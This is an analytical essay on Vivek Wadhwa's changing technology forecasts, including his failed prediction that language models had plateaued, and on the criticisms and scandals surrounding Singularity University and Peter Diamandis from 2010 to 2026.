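His view of which technology was most dangerous also kept changing. The 2017 book names AI as the worst danger but also calls quantum computing the scariest technology of all, and that autumn gene editing terrified him. In August 2022 he argued in Foreign Policy that quantum computing was "even more dangerous" than AI. That December, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he returned to AI with a Fortune article on whether chatbots were a breakthrough or a dangerous tool. In Dialogue, the magazine of Duke Corporate Education, he called ChatGPT "a liar unleashed". Like other columnists, he was following the news, but these superlatives do little to help readers decide which danger deserves attention first.

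Concentrated power became Wadhwa's main theme in 2023. In *Silicon Valley's elites can't be trusted with the future of AI* (2023), he and Vinita Gupta, an Indian-American entrepreneur, wrote that the people running the leading companies chased profit, knew little of how most of the world lives and often had a "god complex". They also accused the large technology companies of lobbying for expensive rules that would lock out start-ups. Their opening example is weak. They wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told an Indian audience in January 2023 that the country could not build a ChatGPT, but Altman spoke there in June, and the question was whether a start-up with about $10 million could compete.

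Their remedies were more specific than most of what Wadhwa had proposed before. They wanted India to train a large language model on public or licensed data, give less weight to social media posts, make the model's workings traceable and share it with the world. They also wanted India to build a huge computing centre and rent it out at cost, much as observatories give astronomers time on a telescope. They opposed restrictions on sharing models because powerful ones were already in circulation. Open models reduce a few companies' control over AI, but they also help criminals. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, November 2026) reports that attackers had been pairing automated tools with cheap open models.

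Wadhwa later dropped the central proposal. After the Chinese company DeepSeek shook American markets with a cheap model in January 2025, officials and academics in India called for a national one. In Dialogue's *Fomo is leading techs astray*, he told India not to build its own model but to create platforms on top of foreign ones. This may be sound business advice, but it gives up the independence he wanted in 2023. He also praised the best platforms for locking in users, which is close to what he and Gupta had criticized Google and Amazon for.

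### The forecast about language models

Wadhwa was as excited as ever in September 2024. *The future is charging at us* (Wadhwa, 2024) compared recent generative AI to the first kernel popping in a bag of popcorn. But by 18 October he thought that this kind of AI had nearly exhausted its potential. The September piece also promoted a breath-testing device from Vionix Biosciences, which he disclosed was his own company.

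In *The next wave of AI won't be driven by LLMs*, Wadhwa (2024) argued that large language models (LLMs), the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT, were near the top of their S-curve. He said they made things up, cost a fortune to train and improved less with each version. He expected the next curve to come from smaller models, from systems that keep better track of context and above all from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit logical reasoning. He called venture capitalists who kept funding LLM start-ups "lemmings".

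His main evidence was a new paper from Apple, presumably *GSM-Symbolic*. *GSM-Symbolic* found that adding an irrelevant clause to school arithmetic problems lowered some models' scores by up to 65 per cent. This shows that the models of the time were brittle, but showing a plateau would take measurements over time. Wadhwa also did not mention o1-preview, a language model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering and had released in September. The next wave of models were reasoning models of this kind.

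Two years later the forecast looks badly wrong. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem dating from 1859, which he had found with Anthropic's language model Claude. The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. A defender of Wadhwa could say that a language model working with a logical checker is loosely neurosymbolic, but the language model found the proof. Investors who picked the leading companies also did well. Anthropic was valued at about $18 billion in early 2024 and at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026).

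He was right that smaller, cheaper models would matter, though these turned out to be language models too. He was also right about made-up answers. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the questions it could not answer correctly.

The S-curve could still fit if reasoning models count as a new curve that began as the old one flattened. But Wadhwa used the idea to tell investors which technology to leave, which required knowing in advance where one curve would end and the next begin.

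Wadhwa was already cautious about AI in June 2022, when he and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus publicly offered Elon Musk a $500,000 bet against human-level AI by 2029. In what is probably a reprint of the article making the offer, Wadhwa and his co-author complain that Musk had "misled the public about how far we still have to go". Marcus had listed five things he thought AI would still be unable to do. One was converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes AI agents doing this for a proof of about 15,000 pages in 24 days. Another task on the list, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen, may take AI longer to achieve.

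### The farewell column

Wadhwa ended ten years of columns for Dialogue in 2026 with *I’m saying farewell. AI is getting started*, written after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Wadhwa says the announcement came "this spring", and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic caused panic that Mythos will expose cybersecurity weak spots*, dates it to the week before 13 April.

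Wadhwa, who usually put jobs first, was more immediately concerned that software could now find flaws, combine them and carry out a whole attack faster than people could respond. He thought many Californian companies were badly prepared and India far worse off, because its businesses and government ran largely on WhatsApp, which an American company owns. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported one industry veteran's view that the main difficulty was fixing flaws rather than finding them. Events since have mostly supported Wadhwa on speed. The CyberScoop article describes a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered these attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

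Wadhwa still hoped that the gains would exceed the losses. He also wrote that nothing worthy of the name AI had existed in 2016, although in 2017 he had called AI the most dangerous technology ever made. He concluded that whoever controls AI will rule the world.

### Who chooses

In 2014 Wadhwa predicted a jobless future "no matter what the government does", yet the subtitle of the 2017 book is *How Our Technology Choices Will Create the Future*. Both can be true if people can't control whether or how fast the technology arrives but can decide who gains from it. Wadhwa came close to saying this in September 2024, when he wrote that the changes would happen anyway and the question was how to make them benefit everyone. Sweden and the United States used much the same machines in the twentieth century but ended up with very different distributions of income.

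Wadhwa did not stick to this position. In the 2017 interview, Myers told him that India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, had refused to allow driverless cars because they would put people out of work. "You can't stop technology," Wadhwa replied, and predicted that Gadkari would soon be jobless himself. Gadkari kept the ministry after the 2019 and 2024 elections and repeated his refusal in December 2023. Later in the interview, Wadhwa recalled that he had called for a moratorium on human gene editing and that believers in life extension had attacked him for it. He said he had only wanted to slow down, but a moratorium makes no sense unless a society can hold a technology back.

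Wadhwa also kept changing his mind about who should make the choices. In *Benefit or Bane?* (2016), he wanted engineers to explain the good and bad of their inventions and help write the policies, as Jennifer Doudna had done for gene editing. In the 2017 book he put his trust in informed citizens, and that September he told Myers that finding solutions was "more your job than my job". In a May 2018 speech, printed as Inc42's *Why I am Silicon Valley’s Greatest Critic And Fan*, he said that technology's creators must lead because policymakers and academics didn't understand enough. Five years later he decided that Silicon Valley's leaders could not be trusted and looked to India. In Dialogue's *Beware the Valley’s fake utopia*, he advised 91 visiting Indian students to learn from the "tech bros" without becoming them.

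Wadhwa's one detailed example of citizens prevailing is the defeat of two American bills against online piracy, which Congress dropped after receiving a great many emails and calls. Wadhwa and Salkever credit millions of ordinary people with overcoming the entertainment industry's lobbying. But Google and Wikipedia had campaigned against the bills on their home pages, so this was partly one industry beating another. The example is therefore weak evidence of what citizens can do when technology companies oppose them.

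His proposals for regulation are uneven. He told Myers that manufacturers should be liable for harm done by self-driving cars and other products, because the technology industry was "getting a free ride". This is his most practical idea, because it gives companies a reason to weigh risks before anyone has agreed on detailed rules, and courts have adapted liability to new machines before, as he noted in 2014 when he wrote about railways and damaged cattle. On incomes he was vaguer, telling Myers, "I don't have the solutions." He thought something like a universal basic income was necessary, but rejected Silicon Valley's version as socialism and wanted some way for people to still earn money. Liability can't replace lost income, because even a driverless taxi that never hits anyone puts a taxi driver out of work.

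## What critics said of Singularity University, and what it answered

Critics had made some of the same complaints about SU that Wadhwa made about Silicon Valley, and the earliest critics did so before he worked there. They attacked what SU taught, and part of their criticism also applies to Wadhwa. Later critics focused more on how SU made its money and treated people.

### Two objections from 2010

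In 2010 the science journalist John Horgan attacked Kurzweil in "Singularity Schtick", a Scientific American blog post that followed a long, friendly New York Times article about the singularity. Kurzweil had argued that the brain is at least 100 million times simpler than it looks, because its design is in the genome, which compresses to about 50 million bytes. Horgan answered that geneticists and neuroscientists had kept discovering deeper levels of complexity over the past decade or two, and that this complexity had held up new treatments. Ten years after the first draft of the human genome, medicine had gained little of the promised benefit. Several targeted cancer drugs had recently failed, as had most attempts to treat Alzheimer's disease.

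Kurzweil was right that the genome is far too small to list every connection in the brain. But it works as a set of instructions for cells in a growing embryo, and someone who had the whole genome would still need to find out how the cells use those instructions.

Singularity Hub, a news site that SU bought in 2012, published a reply to Horgan. Later medical advances also partly counter his criticism. In 2023, 23 years after the draft genome, regulators approved the first CRISPR gene-editing treatment, for sickle-cell disease, and by then there were drugs that modestly slowed Alzheimer's. But Horgan's point about pace has held up well, and it applies to Wadhwa, who in 2017 was still using the genome project as a model of how fast a digitised field can move.

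Horgan also called the singularity movement a cult and wondered whether Kurzweil was now repeating his prophecies just to sell books, supplements and university courses. He gave no evidence for this, and admitted that Kurzweil had seemed "all too sincere" when the two debated in 2008. The cult label doesn't fit SU's students very well. Popular Science's *Greetings From Future Camp* (2009) conceded that the place sounded "a little cultish", but its writer visited and found 40 "stunningly sane brainiacs". The jibe lasted, and when Danaylov interviewed Wadhwa, then an SU vice president, they discussed a version of it, "the rapture of the nerds".

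The futurist Jamais Cascio made a more useful criticism in September 2010, on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. He relied on attendees' accounts of SU, and acknowledged that many of them had enjoyed it. They said the lectures dwelt on spectacular possibilities and left out dead ends, bugs and failures. Students therefore had no way "to filter the flashy from the transformative", or to judge whether a forecast's dates were plausible. The economics teaching was about raising money, and one attendee told him the policy teaching was about how to avoid getting caught up in politics. Cascio thought a course that claimed to prepare humanity for its greatest transformation should offer more than "advice for venture capitalists and cheerleading for true believers".

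SU had invited this criticism by its choice of problems. At the launch, Scientific American reported, Kurzweil listed "Health and medicine. Poverty. Democratization" as things exponential technologies could now address. Poverty and democratization are largely political. The world already grows enough food for everyone. Hundreds of millions of people still go hungry, mostly because of poverty and war, and a student who had learned only about better crops could not explain their hunger.

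In SU's defence, law and finance were among its ten founding subjects, and Cascio conceded that a new feature in *Nature* showed some encouraging signs that SU cared about more than profit. Still, of all the criticisms, Cascio's applies most directly to Wadhwa, because Wadhwa took charge of the curriculum fifteen months later. Wadhwa made a similar complaint about SU's futurists in his 2015 review of *Bold*, so either he had not changed the teaching much or his colleagues had not absorbed it.

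### Scarcity at the home of abundance

The most detailed attack on SU came from a sympathiser, Nikola Danaylov, the podcaster who had interviewed Wadhwa. At a meetup that SU had organised in the Netherlands, he said its business model was to "create scarcity to sell abundance". In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, Danaylov (2015) disclosed that he had once hoped to write for Singularity Hub and never heard back. He also said that he loved SU and wanted there to be many more like it.

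Danaylov's main example was SU's lecture recordings. SU had hundreds and kept most of them private, and he had heard that some faculty feared nobody would pay to attend if the recordings were free. Volunteers who ran local chapters could not distribute the videos and needed headquarters to approve their speakers. Danaylov pointed out that MIT, Stanford and Harvard put courses online for free.

Those universities had less to lose because their students pay largely for a degree, which a video can't replace. SU had no degrees and sold mainly its lectures and the company of other paying participants. But this defence undermines SU's own theory. A recording costs almost nothing to copy, so according to the six Ds its price should fall towards zero and nearly everyone should get access. SU prevented that by withholding the recordings. This is a small but clear case of an owner blocking the framework's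 last stages, a possibility Wadhwa hadn't raised when he explained the framework to his readers ten months earlier.

Danaylov then judged SU against all six Ds and failed it on each. A few of these judgements were jokes. He called SU deceptive because it sold something it did not have, whereas *Bold* uses the word for early doublings that are too small to notice, and he called it disruptive mainly to its customers' bank accounts. He had a stronger case on demonetisation, saying that SU's fee for an event at a client's premises had risen from around $100,000 to between $250,000 and $500,000. SU had not dematerialised either, because its teaching still depended on bringing people together in a room. He overstated his case on democratisation by claiming that SU gave no help to people without money, since Google had agreed early in 2015 to pay for places on the summer course so that the students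 SU admitted directly could attend free.

Danaylov also tested SU against its aim of helping a billion people within ten years. If the number of people reached doubles every year and hits a billion in year ten, it must be 125 million in year seven and 250 million in year eight. SU was about seven years old, and Danaylov said it was nowhere near those numbers.

The conclusion is surely right, but the benchmark depends on the doubling time he chose. With yearly doubling, SU would have needed to reach about 2 million people in its first year, when it had 40 students. To grow from those 40 to a billion in year ten, it would have to double almost 25 times in nine years, or about once every four and a half months. At that rate, it would reach only about 3.4 million people in year seven. An organisation can nearly always say that it is still in the deceptive stage, which makes it hard to use the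 six Ds to judge anything before the deadline.

SU's ten-year deadline applied to each student project rather than to SU as a whole, so the projects from 2009 had until 2019. Getaround, a car-sharing service and one of the best-known projects, had about five million users by then, or 0.5 per cent of the one-billion target. It closed its American service in 2025.

About a day and a half after Danaylov published his talk, Rob Nail, SU's president, called him. Nail said that some of Danaylov's points were good and some were bad, but did not say which. The two agreed that SU would show Danaylov his mistakes, and Danaylov wrote that his argument stood until he saw the evidence. His post, last revised in November 2018, mentions no further answer. Danaylov also suspected that SU's managers were preparing it for sale, most likely to Google, but this looks wrong because the next news about Google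 was that it had cut SU's funding.

### The Bloomberg investigation and Nail's rebuttal

In February 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published an investigation of Singularity University (SU) by Sarah McBride. It opens by recalling that 1,200 people applied for the 40 places in 2009. AVNetwork's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Has Some Serious Reality Problems* quotes that opening and summarises the rest as a loss of Google's money and "dark allegations" of discrimination, fraud and assault. McBride also reported that faculty members were frustrated by SU's focus on profit.

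Google's decision is a fact, and SU confirmed part of it. The faculty's frustration is an opinion held by people who knew SU. The claims of assault, theft and discrimination were allegations, and Bloomberg still called them that in 2019.

Nail, by then chief executive, answered within two days in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He began by saying that many of the accusations concerned "a predecessor organization" and people who had no part in the present one. He meant the nonprofit that SU had been until 2013. This is legally correct, but the new company had kept the name, the courses and the chief executive, as Nail had run SU since about 2011.

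He acknowledged that Google had reduced its support for the summer course, but said this was because SU had already decided to suspend and redesign it. Google still backed another SU scheme for start-ups, he added, and might reconsider when the course returned. His order of events is plausible, since a sponsor has little reason to pay for a course that isn't running. The loss still mattered, because Google's grant of $1.5 million a year had paid for the free places that were SU's best reply to Danaylov.

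McBride's article linked the departure of 14 staff to Google's decision. Nail said SU had postponed the course months before that decision, which left the staff who supported it without work. If so, Google didn't cause the job losses, though SU had still closed its main programme for people who could not pay.

Nail wrote that SU did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices "consistent and compliant". He did not name the auditors. Such an audit can show that an employer has proper procedures and follows them, but not whether a particular person committed an assault or a theft. Nail did not address the individual allegations, perhaps for legal reasons. He closed with a list of good news, beginning with a new group of investors, but did not answer the complaint about profit.

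Nail dated many of the accusations to before 2013, so some could come from Wadhwa's first year or so as a vice president and others from before he arrived. Neither Nail's statement nor Bloomberg's later summary mentions Wadhwa. He does not seem to have commented publicly on SU's troubles, which is a pity, because he had seen its management from the inside and was by then writing freely about Silicon Valley's failings.

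### Job cuts in 2019

Nail left in November 2019. Erik Anderson, SU's executive chairman, emailed the faculty that Nail was leaving to pursue other opportunities and that SU would cut staff, according to the Bloomberg report excerpted in Slashdot's *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO Exits* (2019). SU would not say how many people would lose their jobs, but one person familiar with the plans put the number at about 60 and said that many of them heard the news while working at an SU summit in Athens. Bloomberg described "an extended decline", but added that many former students credited SU with teaching them about new technology and helping them think more broadly.

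SU had raised $32 million the year before and had since bought Futurism, a technology news site. It had also moved out of NASA's research park to nearby Santa Clara. By this stage its problems were those of an events business with high costs, and they are weak evidence on whether technologies improve exponentially.

### A conference in an "immunity bubble"

The next scandal involved Diamandis personally. In February 2021 Eileen Guo reported in MIT Technology Review that he had held his annual Abundance 360 conference indoors during the worst of California's Covid-19 surge, when the state had banned gatherings. Her article, reprinted in The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2021) with an interview about how she wrote it, describes SU as the conference's parent company. About 30 patrons, each paying a $30,000 annual fee, met speakers and staff in Culver City from 24 to 26 January. Diamandis required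 daily tests but did not enforce masks.

SU had already postponed its November executive course because of the pandemic. On 30 November James Del, its head of content, emailed Diamandis and copied in SU's chief executive. He warned of "a PR crisis waiting to happen" and proposed that SU market only the online version of the conference, but it went ahead in person.

According to Diamandis's own figures in the Daily Journal (2021), one of 452 tests was positive, and that person stayed away. Yet 21 of the 49 members, faculty and staff caught the virus (12 of 30 members, 4 of 9 faculty and 5 of 10 staff). None of the 35 audio-visual workers did. They had worn masks throughout and kept to a corner of the office, so it is unclear how much each precaution contributed. The tests failed because the virus can take several days to become detectable, which experts had known since early in the pandemic.

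The number of cases is uncertain. Diamandis said there were 24, but his breakdown came to 21. When Guo suggested 32, he said that was probably low if it included relatives. He also admitted that nobody had reported the cases to the health department, although state law required it, and said that he and half his staff had been ill.

He wrote "I was wrong" in a blog post published shortly before Guo was due to interview him. He maintained that the event had been a studio broadcast with a small audience, but he had no film permit and would not say whether he had known that he was breaking health orders. A Culver City official said the event had probably violated the orders and that the city did not plan to issue a fine.

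Guo's second report, in March, was worse for Diamandis. After the outbreak, attendees were invited to a webinar at which a doctor recommended treatments that included inhaling amniotic fluid and colloidal silver. The Food and Drug Administration classed seven of the recommended products as fraudulent, according to *Attendees of COVID-19 superspreader conference in California offered fake infection treatments afterward* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Open Notebook notes that a company Diamandis had co-founded sold the treatments, and Guo thought he had at least tacitly recommended them.

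Wadhwa had left SU's management years before and had no part in this. The badly run conference illustrates Cascio's complaint, though it doesn't refute a theory about computing. Diamandis, who has a medical degree, trusted testing to replace the slower measures of isolation and public rules, and later wrote that he was "flabbergasted" by how unreliable some tests could be.

### Diamandis and SU since 2025

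In August 2025 the New Yorker published Tad Friend's profile of Diamandis, who was by then promoting longer life. In WNYC's *Selling Eternal Life*, Friend described Fountain Life, a clinic Diamandis co-founded that charges $21,500 a year for tests and advice, or $85,000 for the top tier. Diamandis defends such prices with the usual abundance argument that rich people try the treatments first and bear the risk, and that the treatments later become cheap and safe enough for everyone.

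Friend asked Diamandis what would happen if longer lives let dictators and billionaires accumulate power for a century. Diamandis suggested asking instead about "the benefits of having power in a few people's hands". He believed that AI would bring universal abundance and that intelligent, benevolent people would then share it fairly. Friend thought this required even more hand-waving than the claim that AI would defeat ageing.

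On this point Wadhwa, who by 2023 did not trust Silicon Valley's leaders with AI, belongs with the critics.

SU still operates, but on a smaller scale. Aaron Vaccaro has been its president since 2023. It sells five-day executive courses and holds summits abroad, including one in Madrid in November 2024 and others in South Africa, Brazil and India. Diamandis's conference also continues. Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2026* advertised the March event as "The Rise of Superintelligence & Humanoid Robots", with a free public livestream of selected presentations and the full programme reserved for members.
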